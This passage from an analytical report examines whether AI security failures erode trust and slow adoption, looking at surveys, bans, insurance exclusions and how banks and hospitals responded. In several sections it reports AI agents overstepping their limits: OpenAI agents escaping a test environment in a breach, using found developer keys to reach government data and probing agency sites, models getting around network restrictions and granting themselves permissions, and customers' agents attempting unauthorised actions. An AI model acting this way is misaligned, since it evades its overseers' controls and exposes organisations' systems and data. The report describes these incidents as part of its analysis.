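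FTI's 60% figure for delayed or dropped projects does not measure distrust caused by security flaws, because the survey question combined those three kinds of reason. A company that delayed a chatbot while its lawyers studied a new regulation counts the same as one that dropped an agent for fear of an attack. Even the companies that paused over trust may have been worried about wrong answers rather than security. In the same survey, 62% of Spanish companies named incorrect or unreliable results as a main risk for the coming year, and 60% named breaches of privacy or data security.

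The headline figure is also a share of companies, not of projects, and a company with more projects is more likely to pause at least one. If each project has a 5% chance of being paused in a year, and the projects are independent, a company with 18 projects will pause at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The headline figure could be true even if 95% of projects were not paused.

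A low rate of pauses does not show that a company's AI is secure, either. Spanish companies were the least likely to have paused anything, with 49% reporting no slowdown, but some may have paused less because they did less checking. Only 26% of Spanish companies had tested plans for responding to an incident, compared with 34% across the seven countries, and they were also the least likely to include AI in their general risk management.

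An even higher share of organisations, 76%, had to stop, restrict or roll back AI projects over the past year in a survey by Aikido, which sells software security tools, according to ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security*. The headline describes all of these projects as "halted", although a company that only removed an agent's permission to delete files would have restricted its project, not stopped it. ITPro gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, so it's hard to say how much of the 76% consists of such minor changes.

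Among teams that release software several times a day, the figure was higher, at 98%. This is probably because frequent releases give them more occasions to restrict something, not because they have lost more trust in AI.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, describes a survey published by Protegrity, which sells data protection. At 82.9% of the organisations surveyed, a security or compliance review had delayed an AI project before it reached everyday use. This would include a bank that reviews all new software, if the review delayed an AI project, even if the project passed and nobody's opinion of AI changed.

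Cost can lead similar shares of companies to cut back on AI, even without a security problem. PPC Land reports that 49% of companies in a global survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG scaled back their rollouts of AI agents when costs exceeded value.

| Survey | What put a company in the count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FTI | Slowing, pausing or pulling back a deployment for regulatory, reputational or trust reasons | 60% |
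| Aikido | Stopping, restricting or rolling back a project | 76% |
| Protegrity | A delay caused by a security or compliance review | 82.9% |
| KPMG, global | Cutting back agents when costs outran value | 49% |

These percentages can't be added or ranked, since one company could appear in all four rows. Even when a company reports a single reason, the outcome might have been the same without it. For example, a hospital could pause a project over its price when the project would also have failed the security review.

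### How the question shapes the answer

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covers 204 American executives at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, who answered between 28 April and 25 May. Of these executives, 92% said that concerns about data security, privacy and risk would influence their AI strategy over the next six months.

Buyers can name a concern and still go ahead, as with cloud computing, so the worry may be less overwhelming than it looks. When KPMG asked executives about the biggest challenges to deploying agents, it reported five: data readiness (58%), skills in human oversight (43%), the complexity of agents (38%), technical skills (37%) and understanding of costs (35%). Security is not among them, either because few executives chose it or because KPMG didn't offer it as an answer. Only the first explanation would suggest that few executives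 saw security as one of the biggest challenges.

The previous quarter's results show how far the wording can move the number. Cybersecurity Dive reports four figures from that KPMG survey:

- 91% said that concerns about data security, privacy and risk would influence their AI strategy.
- About 75% were worried about the cybersecurity and privacy risks of AI tools.
- 58% said that cybersecurity risks made it hard to demonstrate a return on their AI investments.
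- 44% identified cybersecurity and employee misuse as their most serious problems.

A journalist could report any of these figures as the share of executives concerned about AI security. The last is the strictest measure, because respondents had to rank their problems, but it still combines outside attacks with misuse by employees. Its rise from about a third in the last quarter of 2025 is a better sign of growing concern than the 91%, which has little room to rise. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) has the same limitation, since 92% of the security professionals it surveyed were concerned about the impact of AI agents.

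Some survey questions ask about change in only one direction. FTI asked whether companies had slowed down, but a company can slow one project and speed up others. EY, another accounting and consulting firm, asked about both directions in relation to the cost of tokens, which companies pay for as they use a model. In its survey (EY, 2026), 98% of leaders whose organisations invest in AI and pay for tokens said these costs had made them reconsider their approach. But more were speeding up their rollout (29%) than slowing it down (15%), and more were expanding its scope (37%) than considering reducing it (15%). A question about security with the same two-way answers might show a similar pattern, which FTI's question could not have detected.

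The most extreme result comes from Caylent, which helps companies run software and AI on Amazon's cloud. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that only 2% of 200 senior leaders said that no conditions would make it acceptable for agents to change production systems on their own. The other 98% would include even those who would accept this only under very strict conditions. Everyone in the sample was already engaged with agents, so the survey excluded companies that had rejected them.

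A year earlier, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services had surveyed 603 leaders in a study sponsored by Amazon's cloud business and Workato, which sells automation software. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. Caylent's respondents could also trust agents with some tasks, such as resetting passwords, but not with others, such as moving money.

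Vendor-sponsored surveys often find that companies need what the vendor sells. Confluent, whose software moves data between systems, surveyed 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries about obstacles to using more agents. A lack of skills and readiness came first at 69%, followed by the unreliability of language models (68%), data quality and infrastructure (66%), and governance, risk and compliance (65%). Although data problems ranked third, Help Net Security titled its article about the survey *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026). Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, cited trouble monitoring agents about as often as concerns over "security, privacy, or compliance".

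A survey can favor its sponsor's interests without any dishonesty, because the sponsor chooses the topics and the list of answers, and respondents can't pick a reason that isn't on the list. A high figure from a security company is therefore weaker evidence for a hospital than the same figure from a sponsor with nothing to sell.

### A fall from 75% to 56% in a month

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked companies about agents more than once, so its results at least allow a comparison over time. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies using agents, the share that let them make some changes to production systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

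The first thing to check is whether chance could explain the fall. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, of whom 16% worked for organisations with no autonomous agents. That leaves about 118. If they were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points either way. July's figure has its own margin. If about as many agent users answered in July, the fall is 19 points with a margin of about 12, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

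But VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to answer, so the respondents were not a random sample, and different people answered each month. The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, so it would be just as small if August's survey had attracted unusually cautious companies.

Plumb considers one such difference, the proportion of respondents with the final say on purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. Among the members of this group who used agents, the share allowing or preparing unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%. That share was above the overall figure in both months, so having more of these respondents in August should have raised the overall figure slightly. If they use agents about as often as other respondents, giving August the same mix as July would lower its overall figure from 56% to about 55%.

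The change in purchasing roles therefore doesn't explain the fall, but differences in industry, company size or experience with agents still could. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the two groups did differ, because large companies rarely adopt new tools that fast.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives a figure of 66% from an earlier survey of 157 companies, which Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* dates to June. It's unclear whether the 66% covers all respondents or only those using agents.

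| Share allowing or preparing unreviewed changes | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| If June's figure covers only companies using agents | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| If June's figure covers all companies | 66% | About 63% | 47% |

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that 16% of July's respondents had no agents, as in August. In the first row, July was a high point, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal. In the second row, willingness was fairly steady until August and then dropped sharply. A reader who saw only the headline would have no reason to suspect that the choice mattered.

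Even a real fall would not show that security flaws caused it. The Hugging Face breach became public in July, so the timing fits, but Plumb points out that the data don't establish a cause. The question was about relying on automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs on an agent before release. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies run such tests said that an agent or AI feature had passed them and then failed a customer within the past year. A respondent who had recently seen such a failure would have good reason to bring back human review, even without worrying about attackers.

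The 56% also combines the 32% of companies using agents that already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24% that were working towards it. If a company dropped its plan, the total would fall even though its use of agents had not changed. The 42% that expected to keep human approval, up from 20% in July, were still using agents. If the shift is real, it is a change in how much freedom companies give agents, which is narrower than a decision to stop adopting them.

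### Attitudes and adoption over time

Other repeated surveys show little sign that companies were abandoning agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) tracks agents using an annual survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm. The share of organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Confluent found a smaller rise, from 29% to 32%, in the share running agents in production.

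In KPMG's American survey, 55% of organisations were deploying agents in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second. With about 200 respondents per quarter, the two-point fall has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't evidence that deployment declined. KPMG (2026) reports in its global survey for the second quarter that confidence in AI had risen on every measure it tracks.

Akkodis, a technology consulting company, found that corporate technology leaders' confidence that AI could be scaled up fell from 82% in 2024 to 48%, according to Bluewin's *Study*. The drop does not by itself show that security failures reduced trust, because someone can think an AI system is secure and still doubt that it will work across a company with old databases and untrained staff. Akkodis's chief executive described the change as growing realism and said that adoption had not slowed.

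SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds AI Trust Eroding Amid Security Risks* (2025) directly links trust in AI to security. It reports that more than 75% of organisations surveyed by AvePoint, a data management company, had suffered AI-related breaches. However, a count of breaches doesn't measure trust, and showing that trust is eroding requires a comparison with an earlier level of trust. The article also describes companies as accelerating their adoption of AI.

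Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, found no statistically significant relationship between an organisation's confidence in its AI security and whether it had experienced a security incident. At face value, this counts against the third link, since people who have had an incident know about it. But the companies differed in other ways. An incident may also lower confidence and then lead to repairs that restore it, and a survey taken only once can't separate the two steps.

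VentureBeat's July survey, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, found that companies whose agents had passed tests and then failed a customer trusted automated tests less, but were more likely to be removing people from the process. This may be because competition or cost drives automation whatever managers think of the tests. Or companies that automate more may have more opportunities to fail, which would produce the same pattern even if every failure made the company involved more cautious.

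The same problem affects a survey of 406 IT leaders by Spacelift, which sells software for managing computing infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Most teams will ship AI-written infrastructure code with little review* (2026) reports that nearly all of their organisations had at least one infrastructure incident caused by AI in the past year. Most still planned to adopt agents for this work, a quarter of them within six months. Incidents of this kind clearly don't stop most companies, but they include having to redo some work, which a manager may treat as a normal part of using AI. A breach that exposed patients' records might affect plans much more, but the survey can't show this because it counts both as incidents.

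Some people also keep relying on systems that they don't fully trust or understand, as in the experiment on computer security advice. Arctic Wolf, a security company, surveyed 1,350 security and IT decision-makers and found that 94% of organisations used language models. But only 53% trusted AI to take narrowly defined security actions, such as blocking a suspicious internet address. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* attributes this to concern about false alarms, which are ordinary errors. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of software teams in another vendor's survey had added AI-written code to their products without fully understanding it.

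### The public and the professions

Surveys of the public tend to have better samples, but many don't ask about security. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and asked in detail about ordinary errors. About 53% of respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% knew that even a definitive answer could be wrong. Only 22% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI could make the right decisions without human supervision.

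The survey had no comparable question about outsiders manipulating a system. The closest question, still about hallucination, was whether AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and 15% agreed. Respondents who distrust AI could be thinking of its mistakes, its effect on jobs or the blurring of what is human, and their answers would not show whether they had heard of prompt injection.

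The survey also shows why a single negative answer is a poor measure of distrust. Almost 70% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to about 121%, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. Quoting only the first figure would make the public look more hostile than it is.

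Eom and colleagues report in their summary that 48.6% of people see AI as "very or extremely risky" for society, compared with 40.3% for generative AI. But in their detailed results, the two highest answers are "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI, and "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI. If respondents saw these labels, the wording may explain some of the difference, because more people will call something "mostly risky" than "extremely risky".

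Surveys that repeat the same question for years avoid this problem. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The rise came in ChatGPT's first year, before EchoLeak and the agent breaches, so those failures can't have caused it.

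In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, while Pew's figure for those more concerned than excited barely moved. Both trends may be correct, since someone can believe that AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited. An international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that people in 17 countries became less trusting of AI and more worried about it between 2022 and 2024, even as its use grew. None of these questions separates fear of attackers from other reasons to worry.

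Professionals who use AI at work are closer than the general public to decisions about critical uses. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers every year whether they trust the accuracy of AI tools. The share who did fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, even as the share using or planning to use the tools rose from 76% to 84%. The question doesn't cover security. When Stack Overflow asked about AI agents in 2025, 87% of developers were concerned about accuracy and 81% about the security and privacy of data. The second figure combines concern about attackers stealing data with concern about companies collecting too much of it.

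Doctors became more favourable to AI over a similar period. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of physicians using some form of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, and the share who were more enthusiastic than concerned rose from 30% to 35%. Much of that use was for paperwork, such as notes and summaries, which is weak evidence of whether the same doctors would let an agent change a prescription, or what they would think after an attack on such an agent.

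### A survey that could detect lost trust

Researchers could test the link between security failures and trust by asking comparable people the same survey question before and after an incident. They would need to collect the first answers before the incident, because people asked afterwards how much they used to trust the system may misremember. Quarterly surveys such as KPMG's would suit this purpose if they included the right questions.

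Those questions would need to separate security from its neighbours. A hospital manager could rate, on the same scale, how confident she is that:

- the system's answers are accurate
- an outsider could not make it act against the hospital's wishes
- the supplier handles patients' data lawfully
- the system will not cost more than it saves

If confidence fell only on the second item after an attack, that would be much stronger evidence than a fall in general trust. The survey should also ask whether the manager had heard of the incident.

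Detecting a change from 60% to 55% would also take a large sample. The change is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so by the formula used for the experiments, each wave would need about 1,600 people. VentureBeat's 118 agent users would be enough to detect only changes of about 18 points or more. Surveying the same companies in both waves would reduce the number needed, because stable differences between them cancel out. If the correlation between a company's answers in the two waves were 0.7, about 480 companies would be enough.

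A comparison group would help rule out other causes, as it did in the study of Facebook users. After a flaw like EchoLeak, researchers could compare companies that use Microsoft's assistant with similar companies that use another one. If both groups lost the same amount of trust, the cause might be general bad news about AI, or the flaw might have damaged trust in every supplier. A third group of companies that hadn't heard of the flaw could help distinguish these explanations, though such companies may also pay less attention to security.

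To connect trust with adoption, researchers would have to ask companies about particular projects. Flux, a company that sells tools for reviewing code, found that nearly half of engineering organisations ran AI-written code in production. Those that held it back had often bought more safeguards than those that released it. *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Flux didn't ask what would persuade the hesitant teams or record their reasons by company size or industry. It would be better to ask each company to name one project it had paused, choose the main reason and say what would have to change before it went ahead. Researchers could return six months later to find out whether the company had restarted the project and whether it had fixed the flaw first.

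## What organisations did about insecure AI

Bans, insurance terms and usage figures show what organisations did, which may differ from what they told surveys. This evidence helps test the fourth link of the claim, that lower trust slows adoption in critical uses. A ban supports that link only if it was imposed for security reasons, covered a critical use and lasted long enough to slow adoption. Most well-known bans fail at least one of these conditions.

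### Samsung and the US House of Representatives

Samsung Electronics banned its employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools at work in May 2023. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, describes reports that several employees had uploaded sensitive data. One submitted confidential source code to get help with a faulty database.

Samsung gave security as its reason for restricting generative AI tools, and a leak of its designs or code could cost it large sums. But its employees had given data to an outside company themselves, without any attack on ChatGPT. That company could train its models on the data, though a contract can forbid such training.

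Samsung called the ban temporary, but employees didn't get wide access until three years later. In June 2026, its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances, began allowing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, a tool for programming and other work. AI News links the rollout to the earlier restriction over data security. OpenAI had sold ChatGPT Enterprise since August 2023, so the lack of a version with better data protection doesn't explain the whole delay.

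The Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to have changed Samsung's mind about using ChatGPT. Yang reports in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* that the head of OpenAI Korea still described Samsung as one of the largest users of ChatGPT on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the breach. He had an interest in saying so, and Samsung may have had commercial reasons to stay, since it also supplies OpenAI with memory chips.

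The US House of Representatives removed Microsoft Copilot from all its Windows devices in March 2024. The reason, quoted in Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024), was the threat of leaking House data to "non-House approved cloud services". The ban covered only the commercial version. Within days, the House planned to review a more secure version for government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024).

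Copilot returned to the House after about a year and a half. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House offered up to 6,000 licences for a year. A low price may have helped, since several AI companies were offering their products to the government for $1, and the House was discussing that price with Microsoft.

Technical staff at the House began testing Copilot in June 2025, the same month Aim Labs published EchoLeak, the data-leaking flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The House had once banned Copilot for fear of leaks, but it still went ahead with that same product in September. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak, which may have reassured the House, or the officials who approved the purchase may never have heard of the flaw.

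### DeepSeek, AI browsers and industrial control

Governments banned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models became popular in early 2025, mainly because of who runs it. In February 2025, for example, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, citing the risk that a foreign government could obtain their data. This risk would remain even if DeepSeek's models resisted every attack. Agencies under the ban can still use American models.

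Private companies have imposed similar bans. Not Ltd's *AI adoption stalls in large enterprises as doubts grow over returns* quotes an executive at Absolute Security, a security company, who said over a third of chief information security officers had banned tools such as DeepSeek because of privacy and control risks. Like the government bans, this shows that buyers distinguish between suppliers, but not that they are giving up on generative AI.

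Prompt injection featured more clearly in advice from Gartner, a research company that many businesses consult before buying technology. In December 2025, it told them to block AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them for the user. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes its analysts as writing that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists dangers including indirect prompt injection, stolen credentials, booking the wrong flights, and employees getting the browser to complete their security training for them.

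Gartner thought that organisations with little tolerance for risk, presumably including many hospitals and banks, might have to block AI browsers for longer. Showing that this advice affected adoption would require a count of the companies that followed it. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, objected that blanket bans rarely last and recommended assessing each service separately.

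In Anthropic's browser tests in July 2026, no prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5. A company that blocked AI browsers only because of prompt injection now has some reason to reconsider. If it keeps the block, it was probably worried about ordinary mistakes too.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, advises owners of critical infrastructure that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved.

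The agencies' advice on safety decisions is based on concerns about reliability. They warn that a model may mislead an operator by inventing a plausible but false answer. They list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk, and give safety and slow response times as the reasons for keeping a person involved. So a power company would have grounds to keep language models away from safety decisions even if nobody could attack the models.

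The agencies also say that language models typically run in a company's business networks, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery. A power company may therefore have no language model in its control room to withdraw. It could still acquire one unintentionally, because manufacturers increasingly build AI into industrial equipment, so the agencies advise buyers to demand details of any AI features in the contract and to keep the ability to switch them off.

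### Banks after the Hugging Face breach

The strongest evidence for the fourth link comes from American banks. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published in November, relies mostly on unnamed banking and industry sources. They said several large and mid-sized banks had set up teams to study how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses.

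Some banks then separated their own AI agents from critical systems, restricted the agents' credentials and blocked their access to passwords and activity records. The banks are also reviewing kill switches. Since shutting down an agent can interrupt a bank's work, they are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

These limits meet the three conditions better than the earlier bans do. The banks acted because of a security failure, the work includes critical uses, and the banks were still tightening controls four months later. One source said the breach had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models, which is close to the predicted outcome.

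However, this description came from one unnamed person and included no figure for delayed or cancelled projects. It also concerned the latest models, so a bank could have delayed an upgrade while using an older model more. Reuters reports that all major US banks deploy agents, including in payments, and that none has suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The banks seem to have restricted what agents may do much more than they cut the number of agents.

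Staying with an older model could make a bank less secure. In the tests described earlier, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted prompt injection better than their predecessors. But a more capable model could do more damage if it exceeded its authorisation, and this risk alarmed the banks. The better choice depends on how strictly the bank restricts its agents and how much text from outsiders they read.

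Banks have also blocked other companies' AI agents. Some customers had given an agent their banking username and password so it could manage their accounts. In October 2026, reports emerged that some of these agents had tried to do things their users hadn't authorised. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley blocked such agents although it said it had not observed any rogue ones on its platforms.

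In these cases, customers trusted the agent enough to share their passwords, but the banks stopped it. A survey of customers' trust would therefore have poorly predicted how many could use an agent to move money.

The banks also had reasons other than security. Bank of America is still working out who would be liable for payments that an AI authorises. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm wanted control over authentication and "the experience", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. A broker might want that control even if every outside agent were secure, because a customer who deals only with an agent may never look at the broker's own products.

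Wurster also said there weren't many agents to block. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab was stopping attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Schwab plans to let outside agents read balances and do research but not move money. Citi already allows limited read-only access through approved providers. So the banks are separating a critical use, moving money, from a less critical one, reading account data, and stopping only the first. A misled agent with read-only access could still leak what it reads, but it can't take money out of the account.

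### Hospitals and unapproved use

Hospitals also refuse particular uses of AI while allowing others. Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*, reports that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other US health systems still rule out some uses. These refusals are easy to miss in adoption figures, because a hospital that won't let AI make a certain decision may still use it to write notes. Only refusals made for security reasons would support the fourth link.

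*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. Agents were in regular use at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The large number of pilots could reflect caution, or just the testing period that any fast-spreading technology goes through.

In the same survey, 72% of respondents said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval. Imprivata would benefit from concern about this, but such cases have been recorded. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that a worker at Johns Hopkins put patients' data into an AI tool that the organisation hadn't approved. Bettelheim describes an earlier case in Ontario, where a transcription agent joined a doctors' meeting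 in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. It then emailed a summary containing seven patients' health information to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

Neither case involved an attacker. They show that a hospital can decline to adopt a tool while its staff rely on it anyway. A ban might make this worse if employees without an approved tool turn to personal accounts with weaker protection. If a security scare led hospitals to cancel their AI contracts, recorded adoption would fall, but actual use could fall much less.

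### What insurers exclude

A hospital that can't insure an AI system may decide against it even if its doctors trust it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written three exclusions for generative AI, effective from January 2026. Insurers can add them to commercial general liability policies, which cover ordinary claims by people outside the business. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each one removes from coverage.

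| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI caused it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury | A customer follows a chatbot's instructions and gets burned |
| CG 40 48 | Personal or advertising injury only | A chatbot defames somebody |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work | A part designed with AI breaks and hurts its user |

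None of these descriptions depends on whether anyone attacked the system. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, the exclusion could apply whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or an attacker's hidden text. Stolen patient records may fall outside these exclusions, since National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that a separate cyber policy might cover a data breach involving an AI tool. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that insurers distrust AI's security in particular.

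It's also unclear how many customers have lost cover. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. There would be only about 48 different exclusions if insurers had filed each one in all 49 states. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number as records in force, but an insurer that has filed an exclusion doesn't have to put it in every policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims.

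Insurers have reasons to hesitate to cover AI even if they think it works well. Bloomberg Law cites the limited record of past losses and how quickly the technology changes. An AI system can also repeat one mistake across thousands of customers, so many losses may occur at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. The average annual loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million. The insurer's risk depends on whether the AI failures happen separately or all at once.

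| | Separate failures | One flaw that hits every hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given hospital loses $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Average total loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bad year | More than $20 million, less than once in 500 years | $1 billion, once in 100 years |

Each hospital faces the same risk in both columns. An insurer with $50 million in reserve could cover the first group, but a bad year in the second would ruin it. An insurer could reasonably fear the second column, because many hospitals use the same few models, and one attack template worked on nine models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. The insurer also doesn't know whether the true chance is 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

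Investors facing the same uncertainty have behaved differently from insurers. Anthropic warned in its share offering that its models had been observed getting around network restrictions and granting themselves permissions. Investors still reportedly ordered far more shares than were available. The two groups may agree about how safe AI is but have different incentives, since investors can profit enormously if the company does well, while an insurer earns at most its premium and any return on investing it.

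Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI, often on narrow terms. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most language models. A hospital whose board requires insurance might then have to wait, and its delay would look the same in the adoption figures as a loss of trust.

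### Developers' pauses and official inquiries

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing more incidents involving its agents. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* calls this the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training in August.

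These decisions show caution among suppliers. A bank that already used an OpenAI model could keep using it when OpenAI stopped training the next one. A cancelled release delays adoption of that model even if no customer has lost trust.

The US agencies whose websites the agents had visited gave little sign of alarm. In one incident, agents found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they posted freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The commission said that no nonpublic information had been accessed, and the department found no evidence of impact on its website or databases. Neither statement was about the agency's own use of AI, so we can't tell from them whether either agency became more cautious about using it.

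Official inquiries are also weak evidence of how customers reacted. An Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in October about the Medicare breach and its slow disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. Either inquiry could lead to rules that limit AI in hospitals or banks, although President Trump said in September that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". Until there are such rules, hospitals and banks can keep using AI as before.

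### How rising totals can hide restraint

Overall use of AI has kept growing. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. In McKinsey's survey, more large organisations were also expanding their use of agents.

A fall in these figures wouldn't necessarily show a loss of trust either. Not Ltd reports that in the summer of 2025, the share of firms with more than 250 employees using AI fell from about 14% to 12% in the Census survey. Analysts attributed the fall to unclear returns on investment. The share among all firms rose to 9.7% at about the same time. The survey question then covered only AI used in producing goods and services. The bureau later broadened it, so the jump from 9.7% to 18% can't be read as growth.

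The bigger problem is that a firm counts as a user whatever it does with AI. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospitals, total use grows exactly as fast as the Census figure.

| Number of hospitals | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for paperwork only | 140 | 200 |
| Letting AI change patients' treatment | 40 | 20 |
| Using AI for anything | 180 | 220 |

The share of hospitals using AI rises from 18% to 22%, while the critical use falls by half. If a security failure caused that fall, the claim about trust would be true of these hospitals but would look false to anyone who saw only the overall share.

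Critical sectors also make up only a small part of a national count of firms. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals and 6 million firms with employees. If every hospital counted as a separate firm and all of them abandoned AI in one month, the national share of firms using AI would fall by at most about 0.1 percentage points. A figure rounded to the nearest percent would probably not change.

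Sector surveys avoid this problem but have others. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) includes separate results for 100 executives at banks and 100 at asset management and private equity firms. Over one quarter, what KPMG calls employee adoption of agents rose from 23% to 56% at the banks and fell from 37% to 22% at the asset managers. This figure seems to be the share of firms whose employees have accepted agents, because the asset managers' other answers (42% mixed responses and 36% resistance) bring the total to 100%. The asset managers attributed the resistance largely to missing skills, extra work and fears for jobs.

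KPMG questioned these executives in May and early June, before the Hugging Face breach, and the Census figure for July is also too early to show much of a reaction. Neither result can confirm or rule out the chilling effect that Reuters' source described in November.

Organisations can expand or restrict their use of agents without changing the total number of organisations that deploy them. In KPMG's main survey, the share of organisations deploying agents barely changed between the first and second quarters, but the share coordinating several agents across their work doubled from 9% to 18%. To detect either kind of change, researchers would need to know what agents are allowed to do. One of Reuters' sources said banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. If banks shared summaries of these records, a regulator could calculate what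 share of payments or loan decisions agents made without human approval, and whether it fell after July 2026.

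## When lower trust is justified and what could restore it

The banks that restricted their AI agents after the Hugging Face breach may have been right to correct excessive trust, or they may have needlessly given up useful work. The breach alone doesn't show how much trust the agents deserved.

### Relying too much and too little

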